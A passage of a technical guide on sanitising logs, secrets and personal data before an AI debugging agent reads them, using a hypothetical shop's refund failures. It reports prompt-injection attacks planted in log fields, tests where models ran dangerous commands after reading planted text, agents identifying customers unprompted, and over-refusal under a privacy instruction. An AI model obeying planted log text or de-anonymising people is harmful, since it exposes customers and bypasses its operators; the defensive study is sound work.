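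*Rare Not Random*, an article by the developer of Betterleaks, the successor to Gitleaks, proposes measuring how unusual a string is instead of its entropy. Language models split text into pieces, and common words form long pieces while random strings break into short ones. The article's example GitHub key has 24 characters and breaks into 22 pieces, an average of 1.1 characters per piece, while "Hello World" averages 3.7. The suggested rule treats anything below 2.5 as a possible secret. It catches short random passwords that entropy misses, but not "password123" or a passphrase made of ordinary words.

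Both measures can also remove harmless identifiers that the agent needs to connect log lines. LangWatch treats this as seriously as a leak and tries to leave commit hashes (which identify code changes) and similar strings readable.

Trained models can use the surrounding words as evidence. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model that labels secrets and personal data in text and can run on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how much the filter relies on context, using short artificial examples. The filter found 70.8% of secrets when a description came just before the value, 41.6% when the description came after, and 36.1% when there was none. According to the model card, the filter can miss new credential formats and secrets broken up by other text, and it may redact harmless random strings.

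A credential proxy already holds the keys it protects, so it can search for those exact values, as fnox and Docker do when they filter replies from outside services. Exact matching works whatever the key's format, and a false alarm is very unlikely if the key is long. Chen and colleagues used the same principle to search for their marked mock credentials.

The proxy can only find values it already holds. In the shop's case, it holds the agent's payment key, but the token in the log belongs to the refund program. The engineer could give the sanitiser a list of all the shop's stored keys, but that would put many secrets in one more place. The sanitiser would also miss short-lived tokens unless it received each new one.

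### Encoded and split secrets

Most methods that search text for secrets fail when the secrets are encoded. Base64, for example, rewrites any data using 64 common characters, and anyone can reverse it. Web requests that log in with a username and password often send both in this form. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) collected 194 credentials from the JavaScript code of 113 business applications, and 50 of them were in base64. Another 37 were inside encrypted blocks of data. Logs may contain a different mixture, but a sanitiser that searches only for plain text would miss some secrets.

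Base64 processes three bytes at a time, so the same key produces different text depending on how many bytes come before it. A scanner that searches for only one base64 version of each known key can miss some copies. It has to check all three alignments or decode the text first. According to Open Source For You's *Open Source Successor To Gitleaks Arrives With Launch Of Betterleaks*, Betterleaks detects secrets with two or three layers of encoding. An agent can also decode base64, so encoding a secret does not hide it from the agent.

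Filters can also miss secrets that are split up. In one set of tests with unusual spacing inside private values, OpenAI's filter found only 63.1% of the sensitive text. A scanner that processes a large log in separate blocks can also split a secret between two of them. LangWatch says its software handles this case.

### Where to sanitise

Every sanitiser leaves untouched the copies made before the text reached it.

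| Place | What sanitising there protects | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| In the application, before it writes the line | All later copies of that program's log | Logs from other programs, such as web servers |
| In the pipeline that carries logs to storage | Stored logs from every connected program | Copies on the original machines, and output that bypasses the pipeline |
| When the agent's trace is exported | The stored record of the agent's work | The original logs and the model's context |
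| Just before text enters the model's context | The model and anything it writes afterwards | The original logs, and raw output that the agent's scripts can read |

Sanitising logs in the application protects the most copies, but every development team has to do it correctly. A pipeline gives the company one place to apply its rules. Slower checks are also practical there if they examine only a sample of the lines. *Keeping Secrets Out of Logs* recommends taking a minimum number of lines from each type of log entry, because a purely random sample consists mostly of common entries and may omit rare ones.

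Sanitising traces at export doesn't keep secrets from the agent, because the model has already read the original text. *PII and secrets redaction*, from the monitoring company Grafana, describes a first layer that removes secrets from traces before they leave the customer's application for Grafana's storage. This layer is optional and, even when it is on, doesn't redact users' messages by default. If the engineer pasted the payment key into the chat, the key would remain in the exported trace. LangWatch removes secrets when a trace arrives at its service, so they have already been sent there.

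Grafana's second layer checks text before each call to the model, which then receives only the sanitised copy. The customer writes the search patterns and can add a language model that looks for personal data and credentials. Pattern rules applied here can cover tool results as well as logs, including anything a carelessly written skill prints. Chen and colleagues recommend that agent frameworks do this automatically. Grafana's pattern rules do not check the model's answers or its reasoning text.

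This arrangement protects the model's context, but not necessarily the agent's environment. If the agent's scripts can open the raw log file, planted text could lead the agent to write a script that sends the file elsewhere without the secret appearing in the context. The sanitiser therefore needs to be on the other side of the trust boundary from the agent. At the shop, the pipeline could produce a sanitised copy of the week's logs and give the agent access only to that copy. A second filter in front of the model would still be useful for secrets that the agent's own tools print.

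When engineers find a secret in a log, they have to fix the code that wrote it and remove the stored copies, including those in search indexes.

### How many secrets remain

Two measures describe a detector's mistakes. Precision is the share of its detections that are real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets that it detects:

```
precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
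recall    = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
```

A detector with low precision makes the logs less useful because much of the text it removes is harmless (false positives). If its recall is low, it misses many of the secrets (false negatives), and the agent can still read them.

Suppose the shop's logs have a million lines, and 2% of them, or 20,000, contain one secret each. A detector with 99% recall finds 19,800 of the secrets and misses 200. If its precision is 75%, it flags 26,400 strings, of which 6,600 are harmless.

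Most published recall figures for real code are below 99%. The table takes recall figures measured on CredData, a public collection of credentials in program code, and applies each one to the shop's 20,000 secrets.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Secrets left out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 21.1% | 70.4% | 5,920 |
| Characters per piece alone | 57.3% | 98.6% | 280 |
| Betterleaks, complete scanner | 91.3% | 87.2% | about 2,550 |
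| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 74.7% | 96.5% | 700 |

The first two results overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the test gave each method a list of strings to judge without requiring it to find them in a file. The complete scanner had to find and judge the strings, and it missed 1,578 of 12,374 secrets, even though its developer had adjusted the rules while working with this dataset. De Bourcy and colleagues counted the small pieces of text that make up a secret rather than whole secrets, so their filter may have removed only part of some keys. When they required the exact boundaries of each secret to match, the filter's combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.842 to 0.617.

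These percentages may not carry over to logs, especially precision, which depends on how common secrets are. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the shop's 980,000 harmless lines, it would produce 9,800 false alarms. If the log contained only 200 real secrets, the number of false alarms would be almost the same, so nearly all the detections would be wrong.

The missed secrets are also unlikely to be spread evenly through the logs. In Mishra's comparison of the three scanners, each scanner found either all the samples of a given key type or none. Logs come from a fixed set of statements in the code, so a scanner that misses one format can miss the secret in every line that a particular statement writes. The 200 secrets left in the shop's logs might all be refund tokens. Before giving the agent access, the engineer should check a few sanitised lines from every type of log entry, as well as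 the overall recall, because a single working token may be enough for an attacker.

### Instructions in logs that contain no secrets

The fake note from the shop's finance team contained no key or password, so even a perfect secret detector would have left it in the log. Outsiders can write text into many parts of a log. *Poisoning the Watchtower* lists web addresses, form contents, attempted usernames and the string a browser sends to identify itself. An attacker doesn't need an account, because servers commonly record failed requests too.

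An outsider may be able to forge a separate log entry. If a program writes user input to its log unchanged, the input can include a line break followed by a fake time, severity level and message. Yuan and colleagues found this weakness in the default settings of Apache Karaf, a platform for running Java programs. The usual remedy is to escape line breaks, replacing them with visible symbols. This keeps the forged message inside the field where the attacker typed it, but a model can still read and follow it.

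*Poisoning the Watchtower* also compared several defences. Without any defence, attacks on its small model, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average. Labelling each field as untrusted data reduced this to 17.3%, and adding a filter for suspicious phrases reduced it to 13.2%. Combining the labels with a restricted set of possible answers gave the lowest rate, 11.8%.

The averages combine attacks with very different success rates. Plain commands to ignore previous instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. A false claim to be an administrator succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 22% with the labels and phrase filter.

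A model that detects an attack may still act unsafely. In Shah's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that never copied a planted command, detected the planted text in 115 of 160 trials, but in 31 trials it ran a different command that Shah classed as dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one text as suspicious and removed the address it would have sent data to, but then ran the rest of the command and changed a live setting.

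Sanitising data according to its structure is more promising than searching for suspicious phrases. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which attackers sent a system specially written requests, which ended up in its records. The system's operations agents were misled by these records and damaged their own servers. Structure-aware sanitisation blocked these attacks without reducing normal performance.

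The shop could apply this idea by passing on only fields with a fixed form that a sentence cannot match, such as the time, a refund number and an error code from a known list. The sanitiser would replace the customer's "reason for refund" with a label, which would have removed the fake finance note. The agent would lose some evidence, because unusual text in that box made the refund program fail. To help with diagnosis, the sanitiser could report the length of the original text and whether it contained line breaks or unusual symbols.

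## Removing personal data while keeping logs useful

After the sanitiser removes the access token, the shop's log line still contains Nora Byrne's email address, her city and the model of her phone. The sanitiser has to find and replace such details while leaving the agent enough information to explain why the refunds failed.

### What counts as personal data

A GitHub token starts with a known prefix and is secret wherever it appears, but a person's name has no fixed format, and whether a detail identifies someone depends on what surrounds it. "Galway" is harmless in a list of delivery zones but can help identify someone when it appears next to an uncommon phone model.

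People who work with logs disagree about what to protect. Aghili, Li and Khomh (2024) surveyed 45 of them in *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs*. They found that 86% considered IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network) sensitive, but only 20% said the same of usernames. Some respondents said it depends on the context, and one gave the example of a healthcare website's log compared with a gaming website's.

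Under European law, whether data is personal also depends on context. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Breyer case that a changing IP address can be personal data if the holder can combine it with information that identifies the person. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for consultation. The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. A log in which codes replace the email addresses would still be personal data for the shop, because the shop can look up whom each code stands for.

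### Four ways to find it

The list of sensitive field names that catches secrets would also find `email=` and `city=` in the shop's log line, but it would miss a name a customer typed into a free-text box. Patterns find values with a regular structure, such as email addresses and phone numbers, wherever they occur. To find names, a sanitiser can use a named-entity model, a small language model trained to mark people, places and organisations in text.

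A large language model can use even more context. It might flag "the landlady of the pub opposite the cathedral" as identifying someone, although the phrase contains no name. Running the model on millions of log lines is slow and expensive, and if an outside company hosts it, the shop has to send that company the unsanitised logs.

In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested redaction methods on 100 artificial CVs they had written, containing 900 pieces of personal data. Pattern matching, combined with a rule that removed the CV owner's known name, caught 88.9%. It missed the names of all 100 referees because the software did not have those names in advance. Three designs that added a named-entity model caught everything. The fastest took about 13.5 milliseconds per CV, compared with 0.2 for patterns alone. For a million texts of that length, one processor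 would need almost four hours instead of three and a half minutes.

All the CVs had the same layout and drew on only five referees' names, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the method handles messier text. The named-entity model also mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person, and the developers had to add a list of exceptions. The model could make the same mistake in a shop's logs with Jenkins, a popular program for building software.

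### Tests on software logs and other text

In *SDLog*, Aghili, Wu and colleagues (2025) labelled the sensitive values in 32,000 lines of real software logs from 16 systems, including supercomputers, phones and web servers. They then collected 41 detection patterns from research papers and three large companies, and compared the best one for each type of data with SDLog, a model they had trained. They tested the model on logs from a system that was new to it, then again after it had also learned from 100 labelled lines from that system. The table gives the recall for five types of data.

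| Type of data | Best pattern | SDLog on an unfamiliar system | SDLog after 100 labelled lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usernames | 72.0% | 73.7% | 99.4% |
| Identifiers of jobs, devices and the like | 23.5% | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| IP addresses, host names and port numbers | 85.1% for IP addresses, 8.1% for ports | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Web addresses | 9.4% to 99.2% | 0% | 88.4% |
| Configuration details | 14.2% | 34.2% | 93.7% |

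The range for web addresses comes from running the patterns in 500 different orders. If another pattern replaces part of a web address first, the pattern for web addresses no longer matches the rest. A small error also caused one published pattern for MAC addresses, which identify network hardware, to miss every address, because it matched only when the address was the only text on the line. Once corrected, it found them all.

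SDLog missed all 128 web addresses in logs from unfamiliar systems, probably because its training data contained so few. Training it further on a hundred labelled lines fixed most of its failures, and labelling them took two to three days. But half of the systems had 50 or fewer distinct log statements, so the test lines often resembled the lines used for this further training. The dataset also has no categories for email addresses or customers' names, so the results cover only part of what the shop needs to find.

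For those, the best evidence comes from other kinds of text. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio, which combines patterns with a named-entity model, found 7% of the most sensitive items, which include religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. GLiNER, an open named-entity model, found 42%, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 57%. The two general language models did best, with GPT-4.1 finding 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finding 77%. Both are now old, so current models would probably miss less.

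Presidio was also one of the tools that found everything in the CVs, but Yashwant and colleagues had added their own patterns for addresses and dates of birth, and their CVs were in English with a fixed layout. A shop has to test a detector on its own logs, because a score from one kind of text can be almost meaningless for another. *PIIBench* (2026) combined ten public datasets containing 48 types of data and found that none of eight existing systems covered more than a small fraction of those types.

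The definition of personal data can change which detector looks best. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compared a new detector with three open ones, from NVIDIA, Fastino and OpenAI, on examples with two sets of labels. The new detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under one set and 9 of 14 under the other, although each detector's output was the same under both.

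Combining several methods makes up for some of their weaknesses. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a general language model missed 22.3% of people's names in an unfamiliar dataset, while the named-entity model from spaCy, an open-source language library, found 95.1% of them. Presidio found every IP address and US social security number. The shop could identify the email address and city by field name, use patterns to find addresses and phone numbers in the remaining text, and run a named-entity model only on the few fields where people type freely.

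### Four replacements for one log line

After finding the personal data, the sanitiser has to put something in its place. Here are four versions of the relevant part of Nora Byrne's log line:

```
original     email=nora.byrne@example.com  city=Galway      device="Fairphone 5"
redacted     email=[EMAIL]                 city=[CITY]      device=[DEVICE]
pseudonyms   email=cust_5e0c91d27ab4       city=city_b81f03 device=dev_2c77e9
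generalised  email=[EMAIL]                 country=Ireland  device="Android phone"
synthetic    email=aoife.kelly@example.net city=Cork        device="Pixel 9"
```

Redaction hides the most information. Suppose 50 lines in the log end in `account_closed`. If they all concern one customer, the refund program is stuck in a loop, trying to pay into an account that no longer exists. If they concern 50 customers, something may be wrong at the payment service or a bank. After redaction, the agent can't tell which of these has happened.

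A pseudonym preserves that distinction, because the same address always becomes the same code, but it hides everything else about the address. For example, if the refund program fails on addresses with an apostrophe, as many customers called O'Brien have, the agent will see only unrelated codes. The sanitiser could report such characters separately, as it could for the "reason for refund" box.

Generalisation replaces a value with a broader category, so Galway becomes Ireland. The agent can still notice that refunds fail only in Ireland, but not that they fail only in Galway. It also can't tell apart two customers in the same category, so generalisation works best alongside a pseudonym.

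A synthetic value is a realistic invention, such as a customer called Aoife Kelly in Cork with an email address at example.net. It suits software that expects a valid email address, but the agent may mistake it for real data and report a problem in Cork or try to contact the customer. A message to Aoife Kelly would reach nobody, because example.net is reserved for examples and has no real mailboxes.

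For this investigation, the engineer would probably replace the email address with a pseudonym and the city with its country. The engineer can remove the phone model unless the failures turn out to depend on it.

### Keyed pseudonyms

A sanitiser can give customers numbers in the order they appear, as Yashwant and colleagues did with labels such as [PERSON_1]. This needs a table of every value seen so far, and two sanitisers working separately would give the same customer different numbers. A keyed pseudonym avoids both problems:

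```
p = HMAC(k, value)
```

HMAC is the function AWS uses to sign requests. *k* is a secret key the shop generates at random, *value* is the email address, and *p* is the pseudonym. Any sanitiser that holds *k* calculates the same *p* for the same address without a lookup table.

The sanitiser must convert each value to a standard form before applying HMAC, which otherwise gives unrelated results for `Nora.Byrne@example.com` and `nora.byrne@example.com`. Numbered labels can have the same problem. Yashwant and colleagues' software ignored capitalisation but still gave a person's full name and first name different numbers, as if they belonged to two people.

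The sanitiser can shorten *p* to make the logs easier to read, but if *p* is too short, two customers may share a pseudonym. Eight hexadecimal characters allow about 4.3 billion pseudonyms. A shop with 100,000 customers has about 5 billion pairs of customers, so it should expect roughly one pair to share a pseudonym. With the 12 characters in the example, the chance that any pair shares one is less than one in 50,000.

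Some developers use an ordinary hash, which has no key, because nobody can run the function backwards. An attacker doesn't need to. Suppose the log contains hashes of ten-digit phone numbers. There are ten billion such numbers, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds:

```
10,000,000,000 possible numbers ÷ 1,000,000,000 hashes per second = 10 seconds
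```

The attacker looks for the phone number whose hash matches the one in the log. A longer hash would not help, because the number of possible phone numbers stays the same. Email addresses are more varied, but an attacker can hash a list of addresses leaked from other companies. With HMAC, the attacker can't calculate any of the pseudonyms without the secret key *k*. In *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, the law firm Stibbe also describes codes with a secret key as stronger than simple hashes.

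The agent must therefore never hold *k*. The key belongs with the sanitiser, on the other side of the trust boundary, and with any service the shop uses to turn pseudonyms back into addresses. The shop shouldn't store *k* in the refund program's settings, because the agent may need to read them while debugging. It also shouldn't let the agent submit its own values to the sanitiser, because the agent could then test guesses without knowing the key.

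IP addresses may need a different kind of pseudonym. Addresses on the same network usually begin with the same digits, and an engineer may need to know that all the failures came from one network. In their survey of earlier tools, Aghili, Wu and colleagues describe Crypto-PAn, which chooses pseudonyms so that if two addresses start with the same digits, their pseudonyms also start alike. This keeps the structure of the network visible, but it also helps attackers, who can send traffic with known characteristics, find it in the anonymised records and work out some of the real addresses.

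### Changing the key over time

If the shop never changes *k*, Nora Byrne keeps the same pseudonym for years. Anyone who collects the sanitised logs could build a history of her purchases, complaints and refunds, and a single clue to her identity would expose all of it. If the shop changes *k* every week, her pseudonym changes too, so the pseudonyms alone no longer connect one week's records with the next.

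According to PPC Land, a news site covering advertising, the EDPB's 2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation describe three types of pseudonym. A person pseudonym stays the same everywhere, a relationship pseudonym differs by context, and a transaction pseudonym changes with every interaction. A weekly key falls between person and transaction pseudonyms.

Each change of key also stops the agent from linking records made before and after it, which the agent may need to do. If the key changed at midnight, a refund that failed on Sunday and again on Monday would seem to involve two customers. For a single investigation, the shop can avoid this by generating one new key when it makes the sanitised copy of the logs. The agent can then link records across the whole week under investigation, but not to copies made for earlier investigations.

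Changing the key gives little protection against someone who has kept the old keys, because they could calculate all of Nora Byrne's past pseudonyms from her email address. The shop should delete each key as soon as nobody needs to contact the customers concerned.

### How masking affects an agent's work

Nobody seems to have published a test in which an AI agent debugs the same failures from original and masked logs. Older studies of automated log analysis suggest that the effect of masking depends on what the logs are used to find out. *Anonymization of System Logs for Privacy and Storage Benefits* (2017) covers 13 months of anonymised records from a computing system called Taurus. Most of the entries became less informative, but repeating an earlier analysis of which failures occurred together gave identical results. *Assessing Data Usefulness for Failure Analysis in Anonymized System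 Logs* (2018) gives a contrasting example, in which logs without usernames are useless for working out how much each user has used the system.

Practitioners report a larger loss of usefulness. In the survey by Aghili, Li and Khomh, 21 respondents had experience of anonymising logs. Of these, seven said it had a moderate impact on the logs' usefulness and eight said the impact was significant. Eleven also said they left some values they considered sensitive in the logs because removing them would make the logs less useful.

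The nearest evidence on agents comes from office tasks. In *BodhiPromptShield*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) gave a medium-sized open model 200 tasks from PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent with access to private information must take a final action. They had a second model score each action's helpfulness from 0 to 3, and they counted the exact identifiers, such as names and email addresses, that appeared in the action.

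| What the agent received | Helpfulness (0 to 3) | Identifiers that reached the final action |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 2.42 | 13.7% |
| Labels such as <PERSON_1> | 2.21 | 3.1% |
| More general descriptions | 2.27 | 12.9% |
| Invented values | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Numbered labels removed most of the identifiers and made the agent only slightly less helpful. Invented values reduced its helpfulness far more, because the agent treated them as real and acted on them. General descriptions often still named the person or thing they were meant to obscure. The three methods also differed in how the software found the personal data, so the comparison isn't exact. In another of the study's tests, the detector used with the labels also removed about a quarter of the harmless text, which may explain some of the loss in helpfulness.

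*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone screens, is more favourable to invented values. It reports that an agent completed fewer tasks when private details were masked. The agent did better when it could see the details its task required, but still worse than with the full screen, largely because the detector missed some details and masked others by mistake. The paper suggests replacing essential details with realistic invented ones and masking the rest. This could work when a value only needs the right form, for example to fill in a box. A debugging agent draws conclusions from the values it reads, so the shop has more reason to prefer labels or pseudonyms that are obviously artificial.

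The shop could measure the effect itself. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes a method for conventional log analysis, in which researchers train a model on the original logs and compare its results on original and anonymised versions of the same test data. To test an agent, the engineer could collect past incidents with known causes and compare how often the agent finds each cause with and without masking. The engineer should run the agent several times on each version, because its answers vary between runs on the same logs.

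### Masked database results

The refund agent may also need to query the shop's database, which holds the same personal data in columns. Masking the results after each query is unreliable. A filter that hides any column called `email` would miss the addresses if the agent's query renamed the column or split each address across two columns. A query can also reveal personal information without returning an address. If the agent asks how many customers have an address beginning with "nora.byrne", a count above zero confirms that Nora Byrne is a customer.

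It is safer to keep the real values out of the agent's reach. A database view is a stored query that behaves like a table, and the shop could create one for the agent:

```
CREATE VIEW refunds_for_agent AS
SELECT refund_id, failed_at, error_code, customer_pseudonym, country
FROM refunds;
```

The agent's database account should have permission to read only this view. The agent then can't search the email column or rename it, because the view doesn't contain it. This also prevents leaks through error messages. When some databases can't convert a value, they include it in the error message, so a query that tried to convert an email address to a number would otherwise reveal the address.

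The shop should calculate the pseudonyms in advance and store them in their own column. If the view called the HMAC function for each query, the agent's account might also gain permission to call it, and could then test guessed addresses. The database and the sanitised logs must use the same *k*, or the agent cannot match a failed refund in the logs with the customer's other refunds in the database.

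Agents also put personal data into their own requests. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a program that checks each tool call before it runs and removes or shortens details that the tool doesn't need. Across 307 calls by three models, it reduced a measure of privacy exposure by 81.2% to 92.0%, and all the calls remained valid. A similar check at the shop could replace a customer's full record with a refund number when the agent asks the payment service about a refund. The test covered data that agents send to tools, so it doesn't show how well an agent works with masked query results.

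### Contacting the customer

Suppose the agent reports that `cust_5e0c91d27ab4` has 50 failed refunds because the customer's bank account is closed. Someone then has to ask the customer, Nora Byrne, for new bank details. HMAC can't be reversed, so a service that holds the key *k* finds her by calculating the pseudonym for each address on the shop's customer list until one matches. This takes less than a second for 100,000 customers. The shop must contact the affected customers before deleting the key, because the search can't be done without it.

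The service should give the address to support staff, not to the agent. It should also ask for a reason, record each request and limit how many pseudonyms one person can look up in a day. Without a limit, one person could restore the whole log to its original form. One professional surveyed by Aghili, Li and Khomh called for a "structured approach" of this kind, because criminal investigations and security incidents sometimes require a real identity.

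The agent could also send the message itself without seeing the address. It would put the pseudonym in the recipient field, and a mail proxy would replace it with the real address as the message left, much as a credential proxy replaces a surrogate token. Ma and colleagues tested how much the timing of this step matters. When their software restored the real values while the agent was planning, 51.0% of the protected values were readable in the text the agent worked from, compared with 1.6% when it waited until the authorised final step. The agent was about equally helpful in both cases, scoring 2.15 with early restoration and 2.26 with late.

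Late restoration does little to stop prompt injection. Ma and colleagues also ran 74 attacks that tried to make an agent send a user's data to an outsider. The attacks succeeded 74.3% of the time without protection, 68.9% when the software restored values for any recipient, and 63.5% when it restored them only for recipients named in the user's own request. With so few attacks, these differences could be due to chance, but successful attacks usually obtained a placeholder instead of the real value.

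The shop's mail proxy would therefore need a rule as narrow as the one for the payment key: it should replace a pseudonym only in the recipient field. If it also replaced pseudonyms in the body, it could write customers' real addresses into a message to an outsider, which is the same risk as with keys. A fixed message template would also stop the agent from passing on an attacker's false request for bank details.

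## Identifying people from sanitised logs

A sanitiser can remove every name and email address from the shop's logs and still leave lines that fit only one customer. Matching such a line with a second source, such as a public complaint about a refund, may reveal who the customer is. A thief with a copy of the sanitised logs could do this. The agent could also do it, either because an outsider planted text telling it to or unprompted while looking for the cause of the failures.

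### Fields that single out a customer

Take a shop with 50,000 customers, and assume for now that each has had one failed refund. One bit of information halves the number of people a record could be about, so getting from 50,000 people to one takes about 15.6 bits. Suppose the sanitiser leaves in the customer's city (500 possible values), the device model (40) and the hour of the failure (24). If all values are equally common and the fields are independent, they supply this much:

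```
needed    log2(50,000)         = 15.6 bits

city      log2(500)            =  9.0 bits
device    log2(40)             =  5.3 bits
hour      log2(24)             =  4.6 bits
together  log2(500 × 40 × 24)  = 18.9 bits
```

There are 480,000 possible combinations, almost ten for each customer. Some customers would share a combination by chance, but about 90% would have one to themselves.

Some values are more common than others, and a rare value gives more information about who a customer is. Suppose 30% of 50,000 customers live in Dublin, 15% of those use the same iPhone model, and 8% of that group had a refund fail in the same busy hour. Together, the three fields give only 8.1 bits of information and leave 180 possible people. But if 2% of customers live in Galway and one in 500 of them owns a Fairphone 5, the city and device alone leave two people. An average over all customers therefore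 understates the risk to those with unusual values.

Real fields are also correlated. If Fairphones are popular in Galway and 2% of customers there own one, the same two fields match 20 people. Adding up the bits for each field would miss this, so the shop has to count how many customers share each combination in its own data.

The attacker may also start with fewer than 50,000 candidates. If only 400 customers had a failed refund that week and the attacker knows that Nora Byrne was one of them, 8.6 bits are enough to identify her.

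### Linking one record to another

The engineer in the refund investigation replaced the email address with a pseudonym and the city with a country, and removed the phone model. The log line still shows the exact second the refund failed. A week has 604,800 seconds, so an exact time can carry up to 19.2 bits of information, more than the city, device and hour together. With 400 failures spread over a week, one occurs about every 25 minutes. If Nora posts at 09:20 that the shop has just failed to refund her, probably only one or two lines match her post.

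The pseudonym would then expose her other lines in the same copy of the logs. It also helps an attacker who can't identify her from any single line, because it lets them combine the clues in all her lines. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic result that four points, each a place and a time, are enough to single out 95% of people in mobile phone records.

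Rare events also help identify people. A customer whose refund has failed 50 times stands out in the log, as does the only person to return a particular product. Engineers often need these lines most, because a fault that affects everyone is usually easier to explain.

Free text can reveal more than all the fixed fields combined. For example, a customer might write in the "reason for refund" box that the cable arrived too late for a concert where they played the uilleann pipes.

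### Experiments on forum posts and interviews

Following up such clues used to take a skilled person hours. Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do it instead. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers therefore knew who each user was and could check the agent's answers. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and identifying links. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user.

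The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases, which gives a precision of 90%, and mostly declined to answer in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

This experiment had no older method to compare with, so the researchers ran a second one in the opposite direction. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their software worked in four steps:

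1. A language model wrote a short biography from each user's posts.
2. A search compared the biographies by meaning and picked the 100 closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. One model chose the best of the 100 or rejected them all, and a stronger model checked the choice.
4. The software kept only the matches in which the stronger model was most confident.

The baseline adapted a 2008 attack on anonymised Netflix film ratings. It compared attributes such as employers, schools and cities, and gave more weight to rare ones.

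| Method | Accounts found at 90% precision | Accounts found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by meaning alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning by language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The number of candidates mattered much less than the amount each person had written. At 90% precision, the complete method found 68.3% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. In a separate test that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, the method found 3.1% of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

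Lermen and colleagues warn that these success rates are probably higher than they would be for typical users, because people who link their accounts publicly may not be trying to hide. The LinkedIn test also included only people who had a matching account. An attacker who doesn't know whether a match exists has to reject more candidates to keep the same precision.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how well common ways of masking text protect people's identities. They had a model write 822 interviews about work, each based on public information about a real person, and removed direct identifiers such as names. The five best of 15 model setups each identified 47–48% of the people. For six setups, counting only the answers the model marked as highly confident raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong answers without checking them. Three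 open models also identified 15–28% of the people without searching the web, using what they had learned in training.

The researchers then applied several defences to 143 interviews, all of which at least one of 12 setups had solved before.

| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
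| Removing passages that a specially trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing personal details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Microsoft's Presidio masked the interviews in the second row, but at least one setup could still identify the person in 85.3% of them, because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a date. Some models treated the false details in the fifth row as transcription errors and ignored them.

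The last defence depends on the attacker's model following it. It was also better at keeping names out of the answers than out of the search results. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already returned that name.

### How far logs resemble posts

A Hacker News user may have written hundreds of comments about jobs, opinions and hobbies. Most lines in the shop's log contain only a few fixed fields, and many of the customers have probably never written anything in public that matches those fields. The 67% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many of the shop's customers an agent could identify, except perhaps among those who wrote at length in the "reason for refund" box.

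Search logs are a closer comparison. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' searches with numbers in place of their names. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, removed the histories in which people had explicitly identified themselves and gave 40 of the others to an agent with web search. The agent identified ten people, and the researchers confirmed their identities from public evidence. The researchers had chosen histories with more than 200 searches that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so the one-in-four rate can't be applied to AOL's users as a whole.

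Ko and colleagues also reused the Netflix data, which looks like a pseudonymised error log: each row has a user number, a film, a rating and a date. The agent received two of a person's ratings, with the dates shifted by up to three weeks and some of the ratings changed by a star, and had to find the person among 1,000 users. GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases, the 2008 method in 56.0% or 60.2%, depending on its settings, and Claude 4.5 in 53.3%. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time. Structured records were already easy to link before language models existed, but someone had to write a program for each dataset, whereas GPT-5 and Claude needed only instructions in plain English.

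An agent inside the shop might not need the web to identify a customer, because the shop's other tables can supply the name. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small tables, such as purchase histories and anonymous product reviews, with one person in both. They then asked an innocent question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, without asking the agents to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 still picked out the shared person in 77% of cases, OpenAI's o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. Each table had only ten rows, so the matches were easier than they would be among 50,000 customers.

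An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's identification rate on these innocent questions to 7%, while its task completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked it to find a particular customer's record, the instruction cut its success rate from 98% to 3%, but its task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it also refused legitimate work. Such an instruction helps prevent accidental identification but is weak protection against planted text, which can tell the agent to ignore it.

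### Defences and their price

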